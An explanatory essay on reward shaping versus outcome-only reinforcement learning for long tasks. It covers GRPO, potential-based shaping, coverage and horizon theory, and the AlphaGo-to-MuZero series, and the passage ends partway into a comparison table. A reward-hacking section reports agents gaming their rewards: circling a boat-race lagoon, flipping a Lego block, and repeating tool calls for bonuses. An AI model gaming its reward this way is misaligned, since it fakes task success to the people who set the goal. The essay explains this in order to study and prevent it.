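# Do Hand-Shaped Rewards Lose to Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning at Scale?

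## Outcome rewards, shaped rewards and the question of scale

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by trial and error. The system attempts a task, a program or a person scores the attempt, and an algorithm adjusts the system so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. The score is called the reward. Designers can reward only the final result, such as a won game or a repaired program, or also reward events along the way that they believe lead to it. Rewarding those events often speeds up early learning, and it also builds the designers' beliefs about the task into the training. Researchers disagree about whether long tasks will always need these extra rewards or whether enough computing power and a good enough starting model make them unnecessary.

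### An agent that books a trip

A customer might ask a language-model agent to book a five-day trip to two cities on a fixed budget, with no flights and a hotel that accepts dogs. The agent has search and booking tools, and it may need dozens of tool calls to produce an itinerary. Researchers use a simpler version of this task, the TravelPlanner benchmark, in which the agent plans the trip but buys nothing. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents*, Wu, Sun and colleagues (2026) ran the benchmark with six search tools and a local database. An itinerary succeeds only if it passes every commonsense check, such as containing no invented hotels, and meets every hard constraint, such as the budget.

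The policy is the trained system viewed as a rule for choosing actions. It produces the next step from the request and everything the tools have returned so far. One complete attempt is a rollout. The horizon is the number of decisions between the start of the task and its outcome. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) treats the horizon as a property of the task, separate from the amount of text a model can read at once. Its length depends on what counts as a decision. In *Planner-R1*, Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), who trained on the same benchmark, count every token (a word or piece of a word) as an action, whereas a travel agent would count tool calls. The successful demonstrations that Wu and colleagues collected averaged 9.2 tool calls and 10,300 tokens, so the two counts can differ by orders of magnitude.

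Both teams trained with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common algorithm for language models. The policy makes several rollouts of the same request, eight in both studies, and the algorithm compares each reward with the group's average:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

It then makes every token in the above-average rollouts more likely and every token in the below-average ones less likely. Suppose two of the eight itineraries succeed and earn 1, while the others earn 0. Each success has an advantage of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. If all eight fail, every reward equals the mean, so the policy learns nothing from the request.

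Credit assignment means working out which of many actions caused the final result, and a single reward at the end gives little information about that. *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey by Zhang (2026), gives the example of one wrong tool call at turn 3, which draws the same penalty as dozens of correct calls after it. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, described the opposite error on the Dwarkesh Podcast in October 2025. He said that a correct answer reinforces every wrong turn on the way to it, and compared the process to "sucking supervision through a straw". Longer tasks make the problem worse because they spread one reward over more actions. Zhang puts a typical reasoning answer at 500 to more than 30,000 tokens, and an agent's attempt at 10 to more than 100 turns, routinely with 100,000 tokens or more.

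### Four ways to reward the same trip

Under an outcome reward, the trip agent gets 1 if the itinerary passes every check and 0 otherwise, so a plan that runs two dollars over budget gets the same reward as a blank page.

Partial credit replaces that verdict with a graded score, still given once at the end. Zhu and colleagues use the formula

reward = valid format × (λ₁·c + λ₂·h + λ₃·C + λ₄·H + λ₅·P)

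Here c and h are the fractions of commonsense and hard constraints that the plan satisfies, C and H equal 1 when it satisfies every constraint in the category, and P equals 1 when it satisfies every constraint of both kinds. With all the weights λ set to 1, a plan that meets six of eight commonsense constraints and three of four hard ones earns 0.75 + 0.75 = 1.5 out of 5. Setting the first four weights to zero leaves only the outcome reward. Zhu and colleagues point out that the best policy is the same under all their weightings. That makes sense here, because every request has at least one feasible plan and a perfect plan maximises all the terms at once.

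A shaped reward adds hand-written bonuses for intermediate events. According to the definition in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), the aim is to speed up learning "without substantially altering the optimal policy". For the trip agent, a designer might add a small bonus for each search. *Learn the Ropes, Then Trust the Wins* (2025) uses a similar bonus. The agent receives +1 for success or −1 for failure, plus 0.1 for every turn with a valid tool call, up to a maximum of 1. The bonus is based on the belief that agents do better when they look things up, which is true of most attempts but hardly of one that runs the same search ten times.

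A process reward scores individual steps, often through a trained model called a process reward model. Such a model could give a low score to a search for the wrong arrival date at the third call, before any itinerary exists. Karpathy explained on the podcast that scoring steps is difficult because a final answer is easy to check against a key, but no comparable key exists for half-finished work. In *Lean4AgenticRL*, Wang, Friedland and colleagues (2026) score agents that write code and operate a computer terminal on the whole attempt, each stage of the work plan and individual tool calls. Program code checks some of the stage goals and a language model judges the others, so the reward combines hand-written rules with learned judgement.

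The vocabulary in this literature is loose. Wu and colleagues call their graded end score "dense", and Zhu and colleagues call theirs "process-level", but in both cases the agent receives one number after the final itinerary and can't tell from it that the third call was bad. Both scores are partial credit. Densification is any change that gives the learner informative feedback more often than the outcome reward does, and both scores qualify because fewer groups of attempts tie at zero. A process reward, by contrast, gives its extra feedback within the attempt.

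### Dense signals that are not rewards

Frequent guidance can also come from outside the reward. A program that plays a board game can search ahead from the current position, find a better move than the policy's first choice, and train the policy toward that move. The policy then gets a training signal at every position, even if the only reward is for winning.

A learned value function, or critic, estimates how promising a situation is. Suppose the estimate for the trip agent is 0.6 after it finds its trains and drops to 0.2 when it books an expensive hotel. The drop singles out the hotel booking before the attempt ends. Chengxi Taylor of the company General Reasoning said in AI Engineer's *Scaling to Long Horizons* (2026) that this early signal has a drawback, because errors in the estimate bias the training. *From Outcomes to Steps* (2026) applies a critic to language agents and reports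 gains of up to 4.1 percentage points in success rate. *Self-Credit* (2026) instead gets dense feedback from a single outcome reward by having the policy write summaries that cite the turns it considers critical. The method compares those turns across successful and failed rollouts to decide which tokens deserve more credit. Neither method needs a designer to specify which events to reward.

Imitating demonstrations gives a model a target for every token, as does distillation, in which a stronger teacher model guides a student. In on-policy distillation, the student produces the attempt and the teacher supplies a signal on each token. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, turned to this method after reinforcement learning on software repair left a 14-billion-parameter model stable but no better at the task. *Beyond GRPO and On-Policy Distillation* (2026) proposes training a strong teacher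 with sparse rewards, then using dense supervision to pass the result to a smaller student. In its experiments on the MATH benchmark, students scored 7.8 points higher with a teacher improved by reinforcement learning than with a raw teacher of the same size.

A system can therefore drop shaped rewards and still learn from dense signals. Wu and colleagues included runs that rewarded only complete success, but every run began by imitating 1,198 successful attempts from a teacher model, so the training as a whole was far from outcome-only. That imitation raised their 7-billion-parameter model's success rate from 0.1% to 19.7% before it received any reward. If all requests were equally hard, the chance of at least one success in a group of eight rollouts would be less than 1% at the lower rate and about 83% at the higher one.

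### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means raising the measured reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. In the standard example, from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), researchers trained an agent on a boat-racing game that gives points for hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared, and it scored on average 20% more than human players without finishing the race. In *Specification gaming* (2020), Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues describe the points as a shaping reward that changed the optimal policy. OpenAI had used the game's own score instead of writing a reward, and had assumed that the score would track finishing the race.

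Each term in a reward is based on the assumption that some event goes together with success. Training favours any behaviour that increases the reward, even where that assumption is false. For example, the trip agent might receive 1 for a valid itinerary and 0.1 for each search, with no cap. If genuine attempts use nine searches and succeed a fifth of the time, they earn 1.1 on average, while an agent that repeats one search thirty times without planning anything earns 3. A second bonus, such as one for comparing hotels, would need its own justification.

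Wang and colleagues faced this problem with their stage scores, since an agent could rerun the same test command several times and be credited with repeated attempts at a fix. They penalized such patterns and used small weights. Before those penalties, a stage that passes its check receives −0.8 if the attempt fails, and a stage that fails its check still receives 0.5 if the attempt succeeds, so passing stages cannot make up for a failed attempt. *OpenReward* (2025), which trains a judge model to use search tools, rewards tool use only when the final judgement is correct. The model searched too much without that condition and too little when trained with an outcome reward alone.

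*MUA-RL* (2025) goes further and rewards its tool-using agents only for completing the task, so they have no format or tool-call bonus to exploit. This prevents some exploits but not all, because a badly specified outcome reward is as exploitable as a badly specified step reward. Krakovna and colleagues also describe a robot arm that was meant to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. Its reward measured the height of the red block's bottom face, and the arm flipped the block over instead of stacking it.

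### Three meanings of scale

In the claim that scale removes the need for shaping, "scale" can mean several quantities, including total training compute and the number of rollouts per task. If the policy succeeds with probability p, a group of G rollouts contains at least one success with probability 1 − (1 − p)^G. At p = 0.5%, that probability is 4% with eight rollouts and about 25% with 57. At p = 3.5%, it is about 25% with only eight. If p is zero, adding rollouts doesn't help.

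The strength of the starting pretrained model is therefore a separate quantity. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, isolated it by training four models to produce a film quotation, rewarding only the exact words. A 7-billion-parameter model that already produced the quotation 3.5% of the time rose to 99.9%, while a 1.7-billion-parameter model that started at about 0.5% reached only 10%. The largest model, with 8 billion parameters, started at zero and stayed there. Strength here means how often the model already does what the task requires, and parameter count is a poor guide to it.

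A graded score for closeness to the quotation raised the 1.7-billion-parameter model to nearly 50%. It also lowered exact matching in models that had practised the quotation beforehand, probably because near misses scored too highly. Clay and colleagues then tried a competition mathematics problem, on which another 7-billion-parameter model began at 3.9%. The outcome reward raised it to 10%, while credit for five intermediate milestones raised it to 92%. The outcome reward had worked on the quotation from a slightly lower starting rate of 3.5%, so no single threshold separates the tasks where sparse rewards work from those where they fail. The milestones also came from one problem with a known solution, which is about the most favourable case possible for denser rewards.

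Experiments often change more than one of these quantities. When Zhu and colleagues rewarded only complete success, all five runs of their 8-billion-parameter model collapsed, while the 32-billion-parameter model averaged above 42%. The larger model started stronger, but it also used more compute in each training step.

### Two positions

On the scaffold view, densification helps a weak learner find its first successes, but more scale makes it unnecessary and eventually harmful, because the designers' mistakes remain in the reward. Proponents usually cite Richard Sutton's essay "The Bitter Lesson" for the general argument and DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model trained largely on whether its final answers were correct, as a recent example. Nathan Lambert recalled in Interconnects' *What comes next with reinforcement learning* that process reward models had once looked like the most promising route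 for mathematics and code, but that scaling simpler methods won. Optimists expect simpler methods to win on longer tasks too, as algorithms get better at spreading one final reward over millions of tokens.

The necessity view is that long horizons will always require denser feedback. Chen and colleagues surveyed 1,547 papers and concluded that outcome-only signals become uninformative as the horizon grows. *Co-Evolution of Policy and Internal Reward for Language Agents* (2026) calls outcome-only reward "too coarse for long-horizon training". Supporters can cite OpenAI Five, which learned the long video game Dota 2 with a hand-shaped reward. They can also argue that the problem will persist as models improve, because people give better models longer tasks. In mid-2025, Lambert contrasted training on answers of 10,000 to 100,000 tokens with proposals for 1 million to 100 million, and leaned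 slightly toward pessimism. He suspected that agent products of the time had learned their long-task behaviour from training on the shorter tasks that make up a long one.

A comparison on one long task would support the scaffold view if the advantage of denser rewards shrank to nothing, or reversed, as compute, rollouts or model strength increased. Both sides would need the same imitation, critics and other dense signals, and the result would have to hold on a longer task too. The necessity view would gain support if the advantage persisted at the largest scale and grew with the horizon, or if outcome-only systems stopped learning without their critic or demonstrations. A finding that shaping helps a small model would decide little, because both views predict it. A win for outcome rewards on short tasks would also decide little. Each view could also prove partly right, if hand-written reward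 terms become unnecessary at scale but dense feedback from critics, teachers or search remains indispensable.

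## Theory of how the cost of outcome-only reward grows with task length

The scaffold view and the necessity view differ on how quickly the number of rollouts needed to learn from outcomes grows as tasks get longer, and part of that question can be answered mathematically. One line of theory identifies bonuses that leave the best policy unchanged. Another estimates how many rollouts a learner needs without bonuses. Published estimates range from polynomial growth, where doubling a task's length multiplies the number of rollouts by a fixed factor, to exponential growth, where doubling the length roughly squares it.

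### Bonuses that leave the best policy unchanged

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. They added a reward for riding toward the goal, and the agent learned to ride in a loop, collecting the reward on every lap. If the reward were 1 point for every 10 metres of approach, with no penalty for moving away, a lap that took the bicycle 50 metres closer and 50 metres back would earn 5 points. Riding straight to a goal 1,000 metres away would earn 100 points, so the circling agent would be ahead after 21 laps unless the reward for reaching the goal made up the difference.

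Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, identified a form of bonus that rules this out. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential. A state is a full description of the current situation, including everything that affects what can happen next. Moving from state s to state s′ then earns an extra reward of

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor, a number no greater than 1 that multiplies a reward once for every step of delay. For the bicycle, the potential could be minus the distance to the goal, in tens of metres. With γ = 1, riding 50 metres closer earns 5 points, riding back costs 5, and the lap earns nothing.

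The best policy stays the same because the extra rewards telescope. Over an attempt that passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on up to s_T, they add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

Every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. If the potential is zero wherever an attempt can end, the total is −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the attempt began. The bonus therefore shifts the expected return of every policy by the same amount and doesn't change their ranking. In tasks that never end, a discount factor below 1 shrinks the last term to zero, so the result is the same.

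The condition on final states is easy to overlook. If a designer leaves a positive potential on an unfinished itinerary, the trip agent can gain reward by stopping there. The potential must also depend only on the state, which rules out a bonus for each search, because the agent receives that bonus every time it repeats the action.

Ng and his co-authors also proved a converse, that any other added term may make a worse policy optimal unless the designer knows more about the task. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends the theorem by characterising all the reward changes that preserve the best policies in a particular task. Designers can therefore use other bonuses safely, but they need to show from the task itself that the best policies stay the same. Capping the bonus so that every success earns more than every failure is not enough. Suppose a valid trip earns 1 and each search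 earns 0.1, up to a maximum of 0.5. A policy that always succeeds after one search earns 1.1, while a policy that makes five searches and succeeds only 70% of the time averages 1.2.

A potential-based bonus keeps the theorem's guarantee, but it doesn't help GRPO distinguish between a language-model agent's failed attempts. All the rollouts in a GRPO group start from the same request, so with γ = 1 the bonus adds the same −Φ(s₀) to each of them, and subtracting the group's average removes it, leaving eight failed itineraries tied. Such a bonus can help an algorithm that evaluates each step separately, because a good potential acts as an early estimate of how the attempt will turn out. Partial credit does break the tie, but only because a failed attempt keeps its points, so the theorem doesn't cover it. Whether partial credit is safe then depends on the task, as with the TravelPlanner scores.

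The ideal potential is the return that the best policy expects from each state. With that potential, the best action in any state has an expected shaped reward of zero and every worse action has a negative one, so an agent could choose well by looking one step ahead, however long the task is. But knowing that potential would amount to having already solved the task. Real potentials are guesses, such as the potential-like terms in OpenAI Five's reward. The theorem guarantees only that a bad guess won't change the best policy, and a bad guess could still make that policy slower to find.

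### The odds of completing a long task

Suppose a task has 100 required steps, the policy gets each one right with probability 0.9, and no mistake can be undone. If the steps are independent, the policy completes the task with probability 0.9^100, or about 2.7 times in 100,000. In general, p = q^H, where q is the chance of getting one step right, H is the number of required steps and p is the success rate of a rollout.

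An outcome reward teaches GRPO nothing when a group's n rollouts all fail, which has probability (1 − p)^n, or all succeed, which has probability p^n. The chance of a mixed group is therefore

1 − p^n − (1 − p)^n

In *Explore More, Drift Less*, Pu, Li and colleagues (2026) call this quantity signal coverage and use it to set the group size for CANOPY, their outcome-only training method. At p = 0.05, coverage is 34% with eight rollouts and 81% with 32. They recommend estimating the success rate on the hardest tasks in a pilot run and then solving for the group size, n. When p is small, n is approximately ln(1 − τ) / ln(1 − p), where τ is the desired coverage. By this formula, 80% coverage of the 100-step task requires about 60,000 rollouts of a single request for each update.

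| Chance of getting each step right | Chance of completing 100 steps | Rollouts needed for 80% coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.0027% | about 60,000 |
| 0.95 | 0.59% | about 270 |
| 0.98 | 13% | 12 |
| 0.99 | 37% | 4 |

Adding rollouts is a poor way to handle longer tasks. At a reliability of 0.9 per step, doubling the number of rollouts allows fewer than seven extra steps, and going from 100 steps to 200 raises the number of rollouts needed from 60,000 to 2.3 billion. A better pretrained model helps much more. Halving the error rate from 10% to 5% cuts the rollouts needed for 100 steps by a factor of more than 200. Because p is approximately e^(−εH), where ε is the error rate per step, a model with half the error rate can attempt tasks about twice as long with the same number of rollouts.

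Training on shorter tasks first may reduce the number of rollouts a long task needs. At a per-step reliability of 0.9, a 20-step task succeeds 12% of the time and needs 13 rollouts for 80% coverage. If practice on such tasks raises reliability to 0.98, the 100-step task then needs only 12. This works only if the long task draws on the same skills as the short ones. Lambert suspects that agent products learned their long-task behaviour from shorter pieces, which is consistent with this approach.

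These estimates are sensitive to their assumptions. If the agent sees an error message whenever a step fails and can retry once, with the same 0.9 chance of success, the reliability of each step rises to 0.99 and the success rate on a 100-step task rises from 0.0027% to 37%. The relevant length is therefore the number of decisions the agent can't repair, which may be much smaller than the number of tool calls. An average success rate can also make coverage look higher than it is. If half of a set of requests succeed 10% of the time and the other half never do, the average is 5%, but coverage with 32 rollouts is 48%, compared with 81% if every request succeeded 5% of the time.

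The formula gives the same coverage for a task with a 95% success rate as for one with a 5% success rate, so outcome rewards also provide little learning signal once the policy has nearly mastered a task.

### Signal and noise in the update

Even a group with both successes and failures can give a poor training signal. When one rollout out of n succeeds, GRPO gives it an advantage of √(n − 1) and each failure −1/√(n − 1). In a group of 32, those values are 5.6 and −0.18, so one lucky attempt dominates the update.

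*Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (Fu, Frans and colleagues, 2026) analyses this problem using the signal-to-noise ratio of the update. Along any one direction in the model's parameters, this ratio is the size of the update's mean divided by its standard deviation. If the ratio for one rollout is r, averaging over N rollouts raises it to r√N, so a learner needs roughly 1/r² rollouts for the signal to match the noise.

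In their model, a task consists of H intermediate results, such as the lemmas in a proof, and some results depend on others. The policy attempts one result per turn. If it has the prerequisites, it obtains the result with probability q, independently of its other attempts. Under an outcome reward, the signal-to-noise ratio is then proportional to q^(H/2). (Fu and colleagues write this as p^(n/2), using p for q and n for H.) Only successful rollouts contribute to the update, so its mean shrinks in proportion to the success rate q^H, while its standard deviation shrinks in proportion to the square root of that rate. Dividing the mean by the standard deviation gives q^(H/2). For 100 results at 0.9 each, the ratio is about 0.005, and the learner needs on the order of 38,000 rollouts. This is also the average number of rollouts needed for one success, so the theorem agrees with the simpler arithmetic.

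Partial credit for the fraction of results obtained does much better because nearly every rollout now receives some reward. Under certain regularity conditions, the ratio is of order 1/√H, which corresponds to on the order of 100 rollouts for 100 results. But the same total multiplies every turn's contribution, so the credit for turn 3 also depends on luck in the other 99 turns.

Rewarding each turn for its own result removes most of that noise. The ratio is then proportional to the average number of results a rollout obtains, divided by the standard deviation of that number. If the 100 results are independent problems, a rollout solves 90 on average with a standard deviation of 3, so the ratio can reach 30, and it improves as the task gets longer. If each result requires the one before it, a rollout obtains 9 on average, with a standard deviation of about 9.5. The ratio is then at best just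 under 1, but it hardly changes with length.

The bound of order 1/log H is a guarantee for less convenient tasks, and it requires that the dependence between results not make them cluster too strongly. Without that condition, the guarantee falls to order 1/√H. The condition excludes, for example, a task in which a short sequence of hard steps must be completed before a large number of other results can be reached. Most rollouts get stuck early and earn little, while a rare one gets through and collects nearly all the reward, so the noise returns.

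The ratio can be good even when the policy isn't learning every part of the task. In the sequential example, the average rollout stops after nine results, so the update mostly teaches the policy about early steps. The policy has to master those before it gets much information about step 90. This is still much better than waiting for a complete success, and Fu and colleagues found in their experiments that the lead of per-turn rewards grew with task length.

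The comparison favours dense rewards by assuming that somebody has a correct list of intermediate results and can check each one without error. The method also needs a separate argument that it leaves the best policy unchanged, because a failed attempt keeps its points, unlike under a potential-based bonus. Fu and colleagues' argument relies on counting every intermediate result as obtained once the agent reaches the goal, so that an agent loses nothing by finding a shortcut. If some policy can always reach the goal, the same policies maximise both the dense reward and the outcome reward.

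### When outcomes contain enough information

Outcomes may contain enough information to learn from even when one kind of update has an exponential disadvantage. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion for a learner that makes better use of its data. The learner starts with recorded attempts, each with a total reward but no rewards for individual steps. It uses regression to find the step rewards whose sums best match the recorded totals, then attaches these estimates to the steps and runs any algorithm designed for process rewards. This is like working out the prices in a shop from receipts that list the items but show only the totals.

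For any policy, the error in the expected return that the learner calculates from its estimated rewards is at most of order

H^(3/2) × √(C · log(|R|/δ) / N)

where N is the number of recorded attempts, |R| is the number of candidate reward functions and δ is the probability that the guarantee fails. To keep the error fixed, N has to grow in proportion to C·H³. If C stays the same, doubling the length of the task requires eight times as much data, which is a long way from squaring the requirement.

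C measures coverage. It is the largest ratio, across all states and actions, of how often the policy of interest takes an action in a state to how often the policy that produced the data did. Suppose a task offers two options at each of 100 steps, the data policy chooses at random, and the state is simply the step number. If the policy of interest always takes the same option at a given step, that option appears in half of the recorded attempts, so C is 2. The same ratio for whole attempts would be about 10^30, because the random policy produces any particular sequence of 100 choices only once in about 10^30 attempts. Earlier analyses often relied on coverage of whole attempts, which partly explains the belief that the data needed to learn from outcome rewards must grow exponentially with task length.

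The difficult part of the proof concerns errors that cancel. A regression could overestimate the reward of an early step, underestimate that of a later one by the same amount, and still match every total. Jia and colleagues show that such errors can't do much harm in states that appear often in the data. Many different beginnings lead to such a state, and many different endings follow it. If the errors on the beginnings varied much, some would be paired with endings whose errors didn't cancel them, and the totals would no longer match.

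Jia and colleagues also connect outcome rewards to potentials. If the learner can restart the task from intermediate states, it can estimate how much better each action is than the average behaviour of some reference policy from the same state. They prove that using these differences as step rewards leads to the same best policy as the original reward, whatever the reference policy. On average, the differences equal the original reward plus a potential-based bonus, with the reference policy's expected return as the potential. Rewarding the expected return without subtracting the value of the state where the action was taken can produce a worse policy. An agent could then earn credit repeatedly for staying in a promising position, much as the bicycle earned credit for repeatedly approaching its goal.

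Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, extended the polynomial result to learners that collect their own data. The required number of attempts again grows with the cube of the horizon H and with a measure of coverage, and is only about H times the number needed with process rewards. Their algorithm deliberately explores unfamiliar states by acting on the most favourable estimate still consistent with the outcomes so far. GRPO samples from the current policy and has no comparable mechanism, so the guarantee doesn't apply to it. The general version of the algorithm also has to solve a demanding optimisation problem in every round, so it is unlikely to be practical for large language models as it stands.

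The same paper proves that outcome rewards can be exponentially worse than process rewards, but this supports the necessity view only superficially, because the gap comes from a complicated reward and not a long task. Chen and colleagues constructed two-step tasks in which the reward function has d dimensions. A learner with process rewards needs a number of attempts that grows with d², while a learner with outcome rewards needs exponentially many in d.

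### The critical horizon

*The Critical Horizon* (Emadi, 2026) shows that length itself can make the number of outcomes needed to detect an error grow exponentially, in factory lines as well as in chains of AI reasoning. If step t was sound, the situation just after it follows one distribution, and if the step contained an error, it follows another. Each later step blurs the difference between the two distributions, because good and bad situations can lead to the same next situation. If each step preserves at most a fraction η of the difference, measured by χ²-divergence, at most η^(H−t) of it reaches the outcome. The number of outcomes needed to tell the two cases apart therefore grows exponentially with the number of steps after t.

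Turning the formula around gives the critical horizon, the greatest distance at which a fixed number of outcomes can identify an error:

critical horizon ≈ ln(NΔ²) / ln(1/η)

Here N is the number of outcomes and Δ² is the size of the initial difference. With η = 0.9, Δ² = 0.1 and a million outcomes, the critical horizon is about 110 steps. With η = 0.7, it falls to 32. Emadi uses this to explain why critics trained on outcomes sometimes give nearly the same estimate for every early step of a long solution. In this explanation, those estimates are the best predictions possible from outcomes that contain almost no information about the early steps.

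Jia and colleagues' guarantee doesn't contradict this, because it depends on C, which Emadi notes grows exponentially with the horizon in tasks of this kind. In the 100-step task, the final reward depends on whether the attempt contains an error, so the state has to record this. A perfect policy always reaches the end without an error, while the policy with a reliability of 0.9 does so 2.7 times in 100,000. C is therefore at least about 38,000, and each additional step multiplies it by 1.11. The polynomial formula C·H³ remains correct, but its value grows exponentially with the horizon because C does. Errors at each step also cause the blurring. A sound attempt goes wrong with probability 0.1 at each step and then looks like any other failed attempt, and by one of Emadi's bounds this overlap limits η to 0.9.

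When a language model is trained token by token, the state is all the text so far, so two attempts almost never share a state. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that coverage of states then amounts to coverage of whole attempts, which can require 10^30 samples. A learner can avoid this only by treating different texts as equivalent when they have established the same facts. Pretrained models presumably do this to some extent, but neither theorem measures how well.

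Emadi's bound applies to a test that uses only final outcomes, whereas a learner usually sees the intermediate steps too. If the learner can recognise that two attempts have reached the same situation, it can combine what it learned from both, which is how the regression on receipts avoids the problem. An error that is very hard to detect from outcomes also does little harm at first. With η = 0.9, a difference of Δ² = 1 and 100 steps to go, the success rates after the sound step and the faulty one differ by less than 0.3 percentage points, because the policy will probably fail later anyway. As the later steps improve, the early error does more harm and becomes easier to detect.

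More rollouts from the same starting point help only a little. If their outcomes have a correlation of ρ, even an unlimited number of them gives no more information than 1/ρ independent rollouts, so at ρ = 0.2 a group of 500 is equivalent to about 5. In Emadi's test on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the correlation was about 0.49. However, rollouts sampled separately from a fixed policy on a fixed request are independent. Correlation appears when the calculation pools starting points of different difficulty, as in the example where half the requests were impossible.

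Emadi's remedy is to add checks during the task. With a check at step 50, for example, information about step 40 has to survive only ten steps. Evenly spaced checks are best if every step blurs the signal equally. With a critical horizon of 110 steps, a 1,000-step task needs at least nine checks before the end, and the number of checks has to grow almost in proportion to task length to keep the data requirement polynomial. This is the clearest theoretical support for the necessity view, but the checks could equally be hand-written rewards, unit tests or another model's judgements.

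Rewarding steps introduces an error that outcome rewards don't have. A policy with a 99% chance of getting each of 100 steps right scores 99 out of 100 on average, yet it completes the whole task only 37% of the time. In a sample of 50 solutions to GSM8K problems, Emadi found that 16% had mostly correct steps but a wrong final answer. Training on complete success from the beginning would avoid this mismatch, but when the policy gets each step right 95% of the time, the learning signal is only 0.6% as strong as that of the step score. Emadi therefore proposes starting with the step score and gradually shifting the weight to complete success as the policy improves. This gradual shift, called annealing, makes the dense reward a temporary aid, as the scaffold view describes.

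### The effective horizon

The number of steps in a task can be a poor measure of its difficulty. *Bridging RL Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan, 2023) proposes a measure based on a simple planning procedure. Before each move, the planner tries every sequence of the next k actions, follows each sequence with m rollouts of a random policy, and takes the first action of the best sequence. With A actions to choose from, each decision requires A^k × m rollouts. The effective horizon is the smallest value of k + log_A(m) across choices of k. A game with thousands of moves can have a short effective horizon if good moves tend to lead to higher reward even when the player acts randomly afterwards.

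The 100-step task is at the other extreme if each step offers two options and only one is right. Random play from the second step onwards succeeds once in 2^99 attempts, so the effective horizon is about 100. If a pretrained policy with a reliability of 0.9 per step replaces random play, one success is expected in about 34,000 rollouts (roughly 2^15), so the effective horizon drops to about 16 for the same task. Laidlaw and colleagues tested the measure on 155 deterministic environments from common benchmarks. It tracked the performance of two standard algorithms better than earlier bounds did, and it also predicted the effects of shaped rewards and pretrained exploration policies. Both shorten the effective horizon, so they are partial substitutes for each other.

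*Unpacking Reward Shaping* (Gupta, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2022) examines how much time shaping can save, which the potential-based theorem leaves open. It analyses a learner that explores by seeking novelty and uses the designer's estimate of each state's value to decide where novelty is worth pursuing. The paper proves that this learner needs fewer samples when the estimate is roughly right and rules out large parts of the task. Final performance doesn't suffer, because the estimate's influence fades as the learner gains experience. The saving depends on how many irrelevant states the learner would otherwise have explored, so a pretrained model that already avoids most of them has less to gain.

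### The assumption that decides between the results

The polynomial and exponential results differ mainly in their assumptions about coverage. Outcome rewards need only polynomially more data than process rewards if rollouts keep visiting the states that successful attempts pass through, and the learner can recognise those states when it reaches them by another route. The data needed for outcome-only learning grows exponentially with task length when the share of rollouts still on a successful path falls by a constant factor with every step.

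Researchers can check whether an agent corrects its mistakes by running one model on similar tasks of different lengths. If each step succeeds with probability 0.9 and mistakes can't be repaired, the success rate falls from 7% at 25 steps to 0.5% at 50 and 0.003% at 100. A much slower decline would suggest that the agent does correct its mistakes, and that the exponential results overstate how much harder outcome-only training becomes for that model as tasks get longer.

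None of these proofs requires the remedy to be a hand-written reward. Intermediate rewards reduce the training needed by giving credit before the end of the task, but demonstrations and stronger pretraining also reduce it by helping more rollouts reach the end. For a policy that almost never finishes, the theory favours the necessity view that something besides the outcome reward must help. How long that help remains necessary depends on whether the policy's reliability improves faster than its tasks get longer.

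## From AlphaGo to AlphaZero, what was removed and what remained

In the board game Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19×19 grid, and the player with more territory at the end wins. A game lasts about 150 moves, and the rules give no score before the end. Between 2016 and 2019, DeepMind published four programs that learned to play Go from wins and losses, each with less built-in human knowledge than the one before. The series is the best-known case of a learning system that got stronger as its designers removed their own knowledge from it. DeepMind removed human games, hand-made features and finally the rules that the programs used for planning. None of the four programs had a shaped reward, so the series is only indirect evidence about reward shaping.

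### Four programs with the same kind of reward

Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, first trained AlphaGo's policy network to imitate people by predicting the moves in 160,000 games between strong players on an internet Go server. The network then played against earlier versions of itself and received +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and nothing before the game ended. A second network, the value network, learned to predict the winner from a position. During matches, a tree search used both networks to look ahead and also ran fast simulated games to the end, called playouts. The input was 48 feature planes, grids that each mark one property of every point, such as whether a ladder (a long forced capture) would work there. AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0, and a later version called AlphaGo Lee beat Lee Sedol,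 the winner of 18 international titles, 4–1.

AlphaGo Zero started from random play. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2017) trained it without human games and gave it only the stones on the board as input. They also merged AlphaGo's two networks into one, dropped the playouts, and used the tree search during training as well as in matches.

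AlphaZero extended the method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess). It no longer used rotations and reflections of Go positions, which had given AlphaGo Zero eight training examples per position. In *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018) found that AlphaZero still won 61% of its games against the version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days.

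MuZero, introduced in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019), removed the rules from the search. AlphaZero had used them to work out the position after each imagined move, list the legal moves and recognise the end of a game. MuZero replaced all three uses with a neural network that learns to predict only what the search needs. MuZero still received the legal moves in the current position and the winner from the real game.

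| | AlphaGo | AlphaGo Zero | AlphaZero | MuZero (board games) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human games | 160,000, plus 8 million positions for the playouts | None | None | None |
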